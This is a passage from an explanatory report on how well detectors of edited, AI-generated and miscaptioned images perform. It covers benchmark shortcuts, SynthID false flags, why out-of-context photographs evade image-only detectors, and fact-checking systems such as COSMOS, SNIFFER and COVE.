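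Results on documents also varied, even when the detectors had trained on part of the collection used to test them. The specialised document detectors had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.92 on altered receipts in T-SROIE but 0.06 to 0.25 on RTM, another set of documents with altered text, so a single score for "document forgery" would not describe their performance on either set.

#### Compression and sharing

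A benchmark should also process its files as platforms do, because recompression and resizing erase many traces. The best direct measurement among the studies above is for faces warped in Photoshop, where Facebook's processing cut a detector's accuracy from 90 to 55 percent. If the detector made both kinds of error equally often, it was 9 times as likely to flag a warped face as an unwarped one before the processing, but only about 1.2 times as likely afterward. In a group where a fifth of the faces are warped, a face flagged in the unprocessed file would have a 69 percent chance of being warped, compared with 23 percent for one flagged in the Facebook copy.

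That test covered one platform in 2019. Most other studies simulate sharing by resaving files as JPEGs, which leaves out the cropping, overlays and repeated uploads that a real post may go through. Losses can be large even without those steps: *Impostor*'s best localiser lost about a third of its average IoU after one save at quality 85. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of 212 works, found that 12 percent dealt with distribution, provenance or removal, compared with 75 percent on making and detecting fakes. This may be why measurements on shared files are scarce.

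The survey also lists five assumptions behind detectors, which a reader can check against a benchmark:

- A manipulated region leaves a boundary.
- A generator leaves a stable fingerprint.
- The test items resemble the training data.
- The traces survive processing.
- Low-level clues, such as texture, are enough.

A benchmark of uncompressed face swaps made with one program would meet all five conditions, but a fully generated flood video downloaded from a social network might not meet any of them.

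#### Shortcuts

Collections of text also contain shortcuts, just as image collections do when the genuine and fake pictures show different subjects. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Voznyuk and Grabovoy that differences in line breaks alone separate human from machine text in several sets of scientific writing. This could happen if someone copied the human abstracts from PDF files, which break every line at the edge of the column, but took the machine abstracts straight from a model, without such breaks. A program that only counted line breaks would then get an excellent AUC, but it would fail if the line breaks changed, as they can when someone pastes the text into an email.

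To test for this, researchers can train a simple program on the suspected shortcut alone, or remove the difference from both classes and run the detectors again. Wang and colleagues removed the difference in line breaks from their federal texts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars still did worse than guessing on drafts by the 2026 models, so line breaks had not caused that failure.

People who build image collections can guard against some shortcuts. McConvey and colleagues took their surveillance frames from two public collections, so that a detector could not treat the look of one as a sign of authenticity. The dashcam stills and consumer photographs each came from a single collection, so a detector trained on those could still learn that shortcut.

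A reader should also ask who or what the genuine items represent, given the bias of some text detectors against non-native writers.

### When Google's SynthID detector flagged apparently real pictures

On 21 October, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's SynthID detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

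Unlike most of the detectors above, Google's SynthID detector reads a watermark. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a public version that Google had opened two weeks earlier. It covers images and videos made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so it should not flag an image from any other generator. Finding a watermark is normally strong evidence that one of these tools was involved. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived screenshots across platforms and helped the fact-checking site Snopes expose a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed.

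The denials and the update are not enough to establish what went wrong with the five images. Three other cases show how such a flag can arise.

The detector may have reported a watermark that was not there. Berg (2026), a photojournalist, reported this problem to Google in February, after the detector flagged authentic photographs edited with masking tools in Adobe Lightroom. One showed four elderly men in traditional Swiss dress, according to heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026), and carried signed Content Credentials recording its origin. Berg attributes the error to precise masking, which he says creates patterns that the detector misidentifies as the watermark, but Google has not given that as the cause.

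A photograph of a real scene may also carry a real watermark. Google announced in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that Google Photos adds the watermark to photographs that users change with its generative editing feature. A politician's assistant might use the feature to remove a litter bin from a picture, and the politician might honestly say that the picture is real. The result "made or edited" would then be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that someone had invented the scene. Google also says that some edits may be too small for the watermark, so finding no watermark does not rule out an edit.

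The third way involves the software around the detector. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, July 2026) described a fault in Google's Gemini chatbot, which could run the same kind of check. Schenk uploaded a real and a generated file to the same chat, one after the other, and asked about each. In all four trials, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file. Google said on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, so this fault is a less likely cause of an error found in October.

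Chatbots can also add claims that the watermark does not support. Novak had Gemini generate a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a McDonald's character. When Novak asked about the picture, Gemini said that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. In January, The Intercept (2026) got three conflicting answers from Gemini about a doctored picture posted by the White House, which showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Its reporters had better evidence from her lawyer, who had been at the arrest and said she had not been crying.

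Calculating the detector's error rate from five false flags requires knowing how many pictures it checked. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.05 percent would, on average, falsely flag five out of 10,000 genuine photographs. Politicians' own photographs of visits and meetings are probably nearly all genuine, so even very rare errors could make up a large share of the flags.

### When a second detector adds evidence

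In October 2026 a TikTok user posted a picture of Trump walking with a man presented as John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) describes how the site uploaded a high-quality screenshot of the picture to two detectors. Hive Moderation gave a 99.5 percent likelihood that it contained "AI-generated or deepfake content", and Sightengine gave 99 percent for AI-generated content. Lead Stories then found the original, which showed Trump alone and had been published by *The New York Times* in June 2025.

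How much the second score added depends on how often the two detectors make the same mistakes. Take the 10,000 images again, with 100 generated, and two detectors that each have a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false positive rate:

| How the second detector behaves | Generated images flagged by both | Genuine images flagged by both | Share of double flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
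| Its errors are independent of the first's | 81 | About 25 | 77% |
| It often makes the same errors | 85 | 300 | 22% |
| It always agrees with the first | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Detectors are likely to share errors if they learned from the same images or use the same general-purpose features. They may also flag an image for the same innocent reason, such as a phone's heavy smoothing of skin. McConvey and colleagues link the poor results of all four detectors to training mostly on wholly generated images, which leaves them all weak at detecting small edits. If all four judge a dashcam still to be genuine, the fourth result adds little to the first. Taking a screenshot can also damage the forensic traces in an image, and that damage can affect every detector that examines the screenshot.

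A checker can measure how often two detectors make the same mistake by running both on a few hundred genuine pictures. If each wrongly flags 5 percent and their errors are independent, both should flag the same picture about once in 400. If they both flagged ten in 400, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

The original photograph was much better evidence than another score. It shows what changed, and a fault in a detector could not have produced it. It also has a publisher and a date more than a year before the TikTok post, so it is very unlikely that someone made the solo version by removing the second man. Lead Stories could have debunked the picture without the two scores, which could not have shown that Trump was walking alone.

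### How to word a finding

The original also shows that the picture is an edited image, a news photograph to which someone added a man. That description is more precise than "AI-generated", the label in the Lead Stories headline. Both detectors' results fit it, since they concerned whether the picture *contained* AI-generated content.

A careful finding names the test, the copy that the checker tested and what the result indicates about how the item was made. Here are some results that a checker might get for the Mill Street post:

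| Result | Wording that claims too much | Wording that the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| An image detector gives 0.99 | "There is a 99% chance that this picture is fake." | "The detector scored this copy 0.99. It also scored 3 of 200 genuine flood photographs from the same platform that high." |
| A tool finds a SynthID watermark | "The flood never happened." | "The tool found a watermark that certain AI products add, which indicates that one of them made or edited at least part of the picture." |
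| The tool finds no watermark | "The photograph is real." | "The tool found no SynthID watermark. Many generators do not add one." |
| A localiser marks the boat | "Someone pasted in the boat." | "The software marked the area around the boat as different from the rest. We have not found a copy without the boat." |
| A text detector flags the caption | "A bot invented this report." | "The wording resembles text from a language model. A five-word caption is too short for a reliable result." |

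The checker should also record the detector's version and the date, because an update can change the result, as Google's did in October. If several detectors gave different scores, the checker should report all of them. Someone who tries five detectors and publishes only the highest score raises the false positive rate without telling the reader. If each detector wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine pictures and their errors are independent, at least one of the five will flag a genuine picture about 23 percent of the time.

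## Why authentic media used out of context passes these tests

Suppose the Mill Street post uses an unaltered photograph of another town, taken six years ago. Perfect detectors would all classify it as an unedited camera photograph, but the caption would still be false. Better training could not fix this because the detectors' results are already correct.

### The equal-rates argument

An image detector receives a picture and either flags it or does not. Let *r* be the share of properly used photographs that it flags. Now assume that misused photographs come from the same pool, so that any given picture is as likely to turn up in one group as in the other. The detector will flag the same share *r* of the misused photographs, since the groups differ only in their captions and it never sees those. Its detection rate and its false positive rate are therefore equal. On a test set in which half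 the photographs are misused,

accuracy = ½ × *r* + ½ × (1 − *r*) = ½.

The *r* cancels out, so a detector that flags 1 percent of pictures and one that flags 90 percent are both right half the time. Changing the threshold changes *r* but not the accuracy. Adding more image detectors doesn't help either, because the combined detector still uses only the picture.

The same reasoning applies to text. Take two photographs and two captions, where Penwick is the invented name of the other town:

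| | "Mill Street, Aldermere, yesterday afternoon" | "High Street, Penwick, in 2020" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of Mill Street | True | False |
| Photograph of High Street | False | True |

The two posts in each row share a picture but have different correct answers. A program that sees only the picture has to give both posts the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. A program that sees only the caption likewise gets exactly one post right in each column. Only a program that considers the picture and caption together could get all four right.

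Even the picture and caption together may not be enough to tell whether a post is true. If someone reposts the genuine Mill Street photograph next week with the same caption, "yesterday afternoon" will be false, although no pixel or word has changed. Whether the post is true depends on when and where someone took the picture, and on the date of the post. These are facts about the world, though a file's metadata may record some of them.

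In practice the two pools may differ somewhat. For any detector on a balanced set,

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (detection rate − false positive rate),

and the difference in brackets can't be larger than the difference between the pools. For example, if floods make up 40 percent of misused photographs and 30 percent of properly used ones, a program that flags every flood will be right 55 percent of the time. It will have learned which subjects people tend to misuse, and nothing about whether a particular flood picture has the right caption.

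### Real captions with borrowed photographs

Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) built the *NewsCLIPpings* dataset, which comes close to meeting the argument's assumption. They took photographs and captions from the *Guardian*, the BBC, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, and made false pairs by matching captions with photographs that belonged to other captions, without altering the images or the text.

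Random pairs would have been too easy. CLIP, the model trained to match pictures to captions, picked the right photograph out of five 97 percent of the time when the other four were random. The researchers therefore used four ways of finding a photograph that looked plausible:

- They took the photograph that CLIP rated as the best match for the caption.
- They looked for another caption with a similar meaning and took its photograph.
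- They took a photograph of the person named in the caption, but in a different setting.
- They took a photograph of a similar kind of place, using only captions that named no people.

The original and the borrowed photograph had to be at least 30 days apart, and their captions could not share any names, except in the set that matched people. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the first method returned a photograph of a flood in New York, and the last returned one of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. The researchers then discarded weak matches until CLIP, given a caption and both photographs, rated the original the better match exactly half the time.

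Every caption appears twice, once with its own photograph and once with a borrowed one, so a program that reads only the captions must score 50 percent. Luo and colleagues also used every photograph twice, once with its own caption and once with a borrowed one, but only in the set that matched people. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP after further training on each set, with and without the captions.

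| Source of the false picture | Image only | Image and caption |
|---|---|---|
| Best match for the caption | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| Similar caption | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Same person, different setting | 50.0% | 61.0% |
| Similar place | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Equal mixture of all four | 52.9% | 60.2% |

Programs that saw only the image scored 50 to 55 percent, as the argument predicts when the pools are nearly the same. The small excess over 50 percent probably arises because some photographs appeared more often as borrowed pictures than as originals. A larger version of CLIP or more training data raised accuracy on the mixture to about 66 percent, but only for programs that also saw the caption.

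*VERITE* (2023) later tested a newer and larger CLIP on the pairs made from similar captions. Accuracy reached 84 percent with both picture and caption, but was still only 54 percent with the picture alone and 50 percent with the caption alone. A better model can therefore improve detection only if it has both the picture and the caption to compare.

#### How people did on the same pairs

Luo and colleagues also had paid online workers judge 200 pairs from the mixture, with five workers for each pair, and told them not to use a search engine. The workers correctly identified 96 percent of the true pairs but only 35 percent of the false ones, an average of 66 percent. A CLIP model trained on all the sets did equally well on these pairs.

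The question's wording probably explains part of the gap. Workers had to judge whether the image *could* belong to the caption, and a well-chosen photograph of a different flood could. They said yes to about 81 percent of all pairs. A person scrolling past a post similarly accepts a picture that seems to fit, so the result still helps explain how such posts succeed.

Outside knowledge mattered. Workers who said a search engine would help were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those who said it would not. All five workers got 31 of the false pairs wrong, and the researchers estimated that someone who knew the people or the background could have solved two-thirds of those.

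#### When altered names gave the answer away

Earlier datasets often made false pairs by changing the text, which could make them detectable from the text alone. For TamperedNews, researchers swapped the names of people, places or events in news articles, and a program had to use a photograph to tell the original article from the altered one. Luo and colleagues trained a program on only the names. It chose correctly 90 percent of the time on one set of altered people, compared with 93 percent for the original system, which also used the photograph. On one set of altered places, it scored 96 percent, compared with 76 percent for the original system.

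A program that never saw the photographs therefore matched or beat one built to compare them with the text. It may have detected that the new names fitted badly with the others in the article. Whatever the clue was, it is missing when someone reuses a photograph with an ordinary, well-written caption.

### How many misleading posts perfect detectors could find

The shares that Chrysidis and colleagues found on X show how much this matters. Of 1,000 misleading image posts with those shares, about 602 would be miscaptioned, 233 edited and 163 AI-generated, with two unclear. Suppose a platform had one detector for edits and another for generated images, and neither ever made a mistake. Together they would find

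233 + 163 = 396 posts.

The other 600 or so would pass. For videos, where miscaptioning is even more common, the same detectors would find 221 in 1,000. Given the error rates from the researchers' hand check of their labels, the figure for images could be between about 370 and 445. The image figure will also rise if generated images keep becoming more common.

Actual detectors would find far fewer, and they would flag some misleading posts only because they mistook a real photograph for a generated one. GPT-5-mini, which wrongly flagged the fewest miscaptioned photographs in Chrysidis and colleagues' tests, would flag about 90 of the generated images in the 1,000 posts and about 91 of the miscaptioned photographs. All 181 posts would be misleading, but half of the flags would be wrong about the picture. If the photographs in accurate posts are similar to the miscaptioned ones, the detector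 would wrongly flag them just as often.

The posts that pass are also more varied than the Mill Street example. Borenstein and colleagues had a vision-language model sort about 27,000 misleading X posts by how the image misleads. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's labels and judged 79 percent of them correct. Images that slant the truth were the most common kind, with more than 7,000 posts. Decorative images that play no part in the deception came second, and images of the wrong person, event, place or time came third.

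The text of one slanted post claimed that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from all devices, but according to the attached image, their app stores had blocked it in Italy and some other countries. Forensic tests and tracing the image's source don't help here. The reader has to notice that the claim goes further than the evidence.

### Cropping, overlaid text and other clues

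The equal-rates argument depends on an assumption that real posts don't always meet. People who reuse a photograph often change the file, for instance by taking a screenshot or, as in most of the cases that Dufour and colleagues studied, by writing the false caption across the picture. Dufour and colleagues also describe how repeated sharing adds layers to an image. A forensic tool may well detect such changes.

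People also put text over photographs in accurate posts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of misused photographs and 30 percent of properly used ones have text across them. A program that flagged any overlaid text would be right 65 percent of the time on a balanced set, well above chance. But it would also flag 30 percent of the accurate posts, and a dishonest poster could avoid it by typing the claim under the picture instead.

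If a program reads the overlaid words, the equal-rates argument no longer applies, because the program now has the claim as well as the picture, just as it would with a separate caption. It still has to check whether "Mill Street, yesterday" correctly describes the scene in the picture.

Cropping alone can make a photo deceptive, for example by removing a street sign that names Penwick. A localiser cannot mark pixels that are no longer in the file, but an earlier, uncropped copy would show the sign.

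Traces of repeated saving can contradict a poster's claim that a file is the original. They are much weaker evidence that its caption is false, since a photo correctly captioned as yesterday's flood would have similar traces after a few neighbours had forwarded it.

#### Benchmarks that one medium can solve

The pools can also differ in subject. Borenstein and colleagues found that images attributed to the wrong place, time or event were especially common in posts about armed conflict. A program could therefore score above 50 percent by flagging pictures of war, but it would also flag accurate war reporting.

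Some published results look like stronger counterexamples. *VERITE* examined two benchmarks for misleading pairs of image and text, and found that a program did best on each when it ignored half the pair:

| Benchmark | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 83.7% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| COSMOS | 64.4% | 72.6% | 66.9% |

These scores do not refute the argument, because many of the test items are not authentic images used out of context. VMU-Twitter began as a test of image verification and contains many manipulated pictures, which an image-only program can learn to recognise. It also has only 410 training images for more than 16,000 tweets, so the same pictures recur with different text. In a sample of 200 pairs from COSMOS, 48 percent had claims that were false in themselves, usually with a loosely related picture.

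Some false posts can be recognized from the image or the text alone. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of an impossibly fat cat and the caption "Adolf Hitler comes back to life". Readers can reject that caption without comparing it with a picture. A picture of a flooded street and a short caption with a place and date contain nothing so absurd.

A caption's style may still hint at whether it is true. To limit this in its test set, *VERITE* removed words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly" and gave true and false captions the same form, often beginning "Photograph showing". Text-only programs then scored 46.5 to 50.6 percent when the false pairs were accurate captions under the wrong photographs. When the false captions were made up, the best text-only program reached 64.8 percent, so invented captions evidently still kept some recognisable wording.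 That could help someone decide which posts to check first, but the caption about Mill Street would read the same whether it was true or false.

### Truthful pictures with harmless edits

The opposite mistake is to reject a truthful picture because a person or software has edited it. An edit detector may give a high score to the dark photograph of Mill Street that the resident brightened. The detector has worked correctly, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the score that the street did not flood.

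Suppose phones have applied AI sharpening to 300 of 1,000 pictures in accurate flood posts. A perfect detector of AI processing will flag all 300. None of those flags is a false positive for AI processing, but if a platform treats each one as a sign of a false claim, the false positive rate is 30 percent. Improving the detector would not lower that figure and might raise it by finding fainter processing.

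*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) concerns cameras that apply generative models themselves. A photo from such a camera may contain generated detail even if the witness who took it never edited it. Whether that detail is harmless depends on the claim being checked. Sharper ripples on the water don't affect whether Mill Street flooded. But if the software guessed at the blurred letters on a street sign, a checker who relies on that sign to identify the street could reach a false conclusion.

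*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users objected that it had falsely flagged their images. The new label is less accusatory, but it is also vaguer about what the software did.

A flag can reduce an honest poster's credibility. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a random sample of UK adults read a text with or without an AI label, and the label made the text seem less accurate. The paper also lists earlier experiments that found no significant effect, so the size of the effect probably depends on the material and the audience.

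Explaining the edit may reduce the damage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money or gave only a disclaimer. Even so, the images lowered trust in the publisher compared with photographs. A note that the resident had only brightened the Mill Street picture might also help, though the study did not test notes about ordinary retouching.

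### Whether a clean result makes a false caption more believable

If a newsroom reports that it found no sign of editing in the old photograph, some readers may take this as support for the caption. The closest evidence on this comes from experiments with warning labels, in which the lack of a warning is similar to a test that found no editing.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU 24 simulated social media posts and asked whether they believed each claim. Half of the posts had generated pictures and half had pictures made by people, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half. One group saw no labels, and a second saw a label on every generated picture. In another group, a third of the pictures were wrongly labelled or left unlabelled.

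The labels helped with the posts they were meant for. People correctly rejected false claims with generated pictures 84.9 percent of the time when the pictures were labeled and 82.1 percent when they were not. But the groups with labels were less willing to believe true claims with generated pictures. They were also more likely to believe *false* claims with human-made pictures, the category that includes the old flood photograph. The researchers' statistical model implies that correct rejections of those claims fell by about three percentage points.

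Overall, people who saw labels were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. If the label had only made them more careful, they should have done better on at least some posts and no worse on the rest.

Both effects are small, but they apply to very different numbers of posts. Suppose someone reads the 1,000 misleading posts from the earlier calculation. A gain of 2.8 points on the 163 generated images would prevent about 5 false beliefs, while a loss of 3 points on the 602 miscaptioned images would add about 18. This is only a rough illustration, because the participants knew they were looking for false claims, and people on a real platform may pay less attention to both the labels and the claims.

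Psychologists had already found a similar effect with warnings about false news. Pennycook (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, reports that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people rate the remaining headlines as more accurate. David Rand, a co-author, explained to MIT News that readers may assume someone has checked whatever carries no warning. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that a study by Altay and Gilardi of AI labels on headlines found no such effect, and they suggest that images may work differently from text.

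An explicit statement about a file's origin could have a stronger effect than a missing label. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the US and UK a feed modelled on Twitter, first without and then with records of where each picture or video came from and how it had changed. The records made people more doubtful of deceptive composites, as they should. For media that was not composited, trust and belief sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

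Some participants also disbelieved honest media when the record was incomplete or invalid. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the record's credibility with the content's. A damaged record may therefore lead people to doubt the resident's accurate post, and an intact one may lead them to believe the false caption.

YouTube now labels videos "Captured with a camera" when their signed metadata confirms it. Viewers could take that label as support for a false title too. A newsroom that publishes a clean result can at least add that the test did not examine the caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend similar explanations for AI labels, but also call for research into whether they prevent the labels' side effects.

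## Checking whether a picture and its caption belong together

A checker needs evidence from outside the post to find out that the old flood photograph has a false caption. A 2020 newspaper page with the same picture and the name of another town would be enough. Fact-checkers usually find such pages by hand, and several research systems try to automate the search, the comparison with the caption, or both.

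### Tracing the flood photograph by hand

Many fact-checkers work through five questions about a picture: whether anyone has used it before, who took it, when, where and why. To test how well programs can answer them, Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, collected 1,676 pictures that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated. For the Mill Street post, the questions lead to these steps:

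1. Search for earlier copies. A reverse image search takes a picture instead of words and returns pages that contain the same picture or part of it. Engines index different pages, so it is worth trying several.
2. Open the oldest results. The checker should make sure that the picture belonged to the page on the date shown, because a website may display a new picture beside an old article.
3. Establish the place and date. The oldest page may give both. If not, shop signs and rooflines may match street-level imagery, and shadows or old weather records may narrow down the date.
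4. Compare each part of the caption with what the search found.
5. Write down what remains unknown.

Suppose the search finds the photograph in a Penwick newspaper from March 2020. The checker's notes might look like this:

| Question | What the post says or implies | What the checker found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did someone take the picture? | Yesterday afternoon | A newspaper published it in March 2020 | False |
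| Where? | Mill Street, Aldermere | The shop signs match High Street, Penwick | False |
| Who took it? | The person posting it | The newspaper credits "a reader" | Unknown |
| Did Mill Street flood yesterday? | Yes | Nothing either way | Unknown |

The last row is easy to forget. The picture is not evidence of a flood in Aldermere, but the town may still have flooded. To find out, a checker has to call someone there or look for other pictures.

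The photograph is at least as old as the oldest copy the search engine finds. If that copy is from 2020, a caption saying the photograph was taken yesterday is false, however many newer pages repeat it. Finding nothing older than this morning doesn't confirm the caption, because the engine may have missed earlier copies.

Of the fact checks that Tonglet and colleagues collected, 86 percent mention reverse image search, while fewer than 2 percent mention working out the location from the scene. One picture supposedly showed the civil war in northern Ethiopia. A search led to a post from August 2019 in which the *Addis Standard*, an Ethiopian news outlet, said the picture showed a joint exercise by US and Ethiopian soldiers.

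This was much harder for programs in 2024. The best combination of model and evidence gave the exact date for 7.6 percent of the test pictures and the right year for 19.8 percent.

### When to run forensic tests first

Unlike a forensic test, a search can expose miscaptioned photographs, the most common kind of misleading picture, so it usually comes first. In tests by Tonglet and colleagues, Google's engine found a usable page with a matching picture for 66.2 percent of the images known to have earlier copies. At that rate, searching once for each of the 602 miscaptioned pictures in the earlier example of 1,000 misleading posts would expose about 400, if all 602 had earlier copies.

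A search also helps with edited pictures, since it may find the original or a better copy for forensic tests.

The order should change when the dispute is about how someone made the picture. If a neighbour says that the flood picture is AI-generated, a watermark check takes seconds and addresses that claim. Starting there also makes sense if the picture has an obvious flaw, such as a person with three hands, or if a witness has sent the original file with its metadata. A newly generated picture may have no earlier copies, so a long search for them could be wasted. A platform that receives millions of uploads can't trace each one by hand and has to sort them automatically first.

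### Comparing two captions of one picture

A search often returns the same picture with several captions. Aneja, Bregler and Nießner (2021), in *COSMOS*, built a program that takes one image and two captions and looks for a conflict between them. It works in three steps:

1. An object detector draws boxes around up to ten objects in the picture.
2. For each caption, a network picks the box that fits it best. The researchers trained this network on about 200,000 images, mostly from news sites, by teaching it to score an image's own caption above a random one.
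3. The program calls the picture out of context if the two chosen boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5 and the captions' similarity in meaning is below 0.5.

The boxes matter because two different captions can both be true. "Amanda Faliano at a birthday celebration" and "the baby giraffe turned a year old" describe different parts of one zoo photograph. But two captions conflict if they describe the same people in the same picture and disagree about the place and date, as when one put Barack Obama and Anthony Fauci in a Wuhan laboratory in 2015 and another put them in a Maryland laboratory in 2014.

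The program correctly classified about 85 percent of the 1,700 test images, half of which were out of context. But it cannot tell which caption is false, and it will not flag two posts that repeat the same false caption. It might also miss the conflict between "Flooding in Mill Street, Aldermere" and "Flooding in High Street, Penwick", because the captions differ only in their place names.

*ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (Aneja, Midoglu and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest to detect real photographs with misleading captions. These are a kind of cheapfake, which is misleading media made without AI. The first task used two captions per image, with a public test set of 1,000 images. In the second, entrants had 100 images with one caption each and had to judge whether the caption was genuine. The organisers expected even people to find the second task hard if they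 didn't already know where a picture came from. They also scored entries on speed and size, because a quick warning may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one.

### Judging one picture and one caption

A program that has only the picture and one caption, and can't search for more, has to decide whether the words fit the scene. Versions of CLIP that Luo and colleagues trained for this were right about 60 to 66 percent of the time on *NewsCLIPpings*, where half the captions are paired with a photograph from another news story.

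Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Multimodal Out-of-Context Detection with Soft Logic Regularization*, tried to make such a verdict easier to check by dividing the caption into phrases. Their rule is that a caption fits only if every phrase does, so during training

P(caption fits) = P(phrase 1 fits) × P(phrase 2 fits) × …

If a program gives "a flooded street" 0.95, "Mill Street" 0.6 and "yesterday" 0.9, the product is about 0.51, and "Mill Street" is the phrase to check. Scoring captions this way raised CLIP's accuracy on the mixed NewsCLIPpings set from 67.3 to 70.5 percent. The gain is modest, probably because nothing in the picture shows whether it is from yesterday. Full Fact's *How to spot misleading images online* (2020) describes a picture that thousands of people shared as a London rally for Donald Trump and the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. That example would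 be just as hard, because a picture of a crowd fits a caption about a rally whichever event the crowd attended.

A program that takes both a picture and its caption may still rely on only one of them. Using only one was enough to get the best results on the two older benchmarks that *VERITE* examined. One program that takes both received the same picture with three different captions and answered "true" every time.

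The *VERITE* test set makes this strategy fail by reusing its pictures and true captions in false pairs. Each of its 338 pictures appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, and 324 of the true captions also appear with a similar but wrong picture. One photograph shows a railway bridge that collapsed in Russia in June 2020. Its false caption attributes the collapse to the 2022 war in Ukraine, and its true caption also appears under a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile.

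### Adding evidence from the web

*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2022) describes CCN, a program that uses the results of two searches. One search uses the picture to find text from pages that contain it, and the other uses the caption to find pictures. CCN then compares the caption with the text found, the picture with the pictures found, and the picture with the caption.

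Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduced SNIFFER, which also writes an explanation. It first checks the caption against the picture, with the help of a Google tool that suggests names for the people and things shown. A language model then checks the caption against text from pages found by reverse image search. Finally, the model combines both results into a verdict and writes the explanation. The table shows the accuracy that Qi and colleagues report on the mixed NewsCLIPpings set.

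| Method | What it compares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Picture and caption | 66.0% |
| DT-Transformer | Picture and caption, with more varied training data | 77.1% |
| CCN | Picture, caption, web text and web pictures | 84.7% |
| SNIFFER | Picture, caption, suggested names and web text | 88.4% |

The web text added little to SNIFFER's score. Without it, the program was right 88.2 percent of the time. Removing the suggested names as well lowered that to 83.1 percent. But the names may contain much of the same information as the web text, since Google's tool can take them from pages with matching pictures. Fewer than 60 percent of the test pairs had any web text, which also limited how much it could help.

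To test whether SNIFFER's explanations persuade people, Qi and colleagues showed ten participants 20 false pairs. The participants initially recognised 69 percent as false. After reading SNIFFER's verdict and explanation, they changed their minds on 87 percent of the others. Because every pair was false, the test doesn't show whether a mistaken explanation of a true pair would be equally persuasive.

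### Finding the true context before judging the caption

COVE, from Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, follows the manual procedure more closely. It first works out where the picture came from and only then judges the caption:

1. It collects captions from web pages with matching pictures, looks for people and landmarks that have Wikipedia pages, and has a model describe the scene.
2. From this evidence, a language model fills in seven items: the source, date, place, people, things, event and reason for the picture. It can answer "Unknown".
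3. If the date or place is missing, it looks for clues in Wikipedia. For example, a known event and place may reveal the date.
4. A model compares the caption with the completed list and decides whether the caption is accurate.

Some captions never reach the last step, because a simple rule about matching web captions has already decided them.

Tonglet and colleagues tested COVE and three other systems on NewsCLIPpings and on 624 real pictures from the earlier collection of fact checks. Each of the 624 pictures has both the false caption that fact-checkers investigated and an accurate one that GPT-4 wrote from their findings. All four systems used web evidence.

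| System | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, real cases | False captions caught, real cases | Accurate captions wrongly flagged, real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 57.2% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 13.6% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 0.3% |

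Every system that had to find its own evidence fell from around 90 percent accuracy to little better than guessing on real cases. COVE was the most accurate of these, but it also flagged most of the accurate captions. It was only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a false caption as an accurate one, while SNIFFER was about 1.9 times as likely. A flag from SNIFFER is therefore stronger evidence that a caption is false, although SNIFFER missed three-quarters of the false captions.

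The last row suggests that finding the context is the hard part and comparing it with the caption is fairly easy. It makes the comparison look somewhat easier than it is, because GPT-4 wrote the accurate captions from the same context. But a review of COVE's mistakes on real cases supports the same conclusion. Wrong context items caused 57 percent of the mistakes, missing items caused 37 percent, and faulty reasoning by Llama 3 caused only about 1 percent.

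Several differences between the two collections help explain the drop. NewsCLIPpings uses photographs from large English-language newspapers, so a search often returns a page with a clear and accurate caption. The real pictures came mainly from India and Ethiopia, were of lower quality, and returned pages in languages such as Amharic and Telugu when searched. Irrelevant Wikipedia entries caused a third of COVE's errors on these pictures but none in the sample from NewsCLIPpings.

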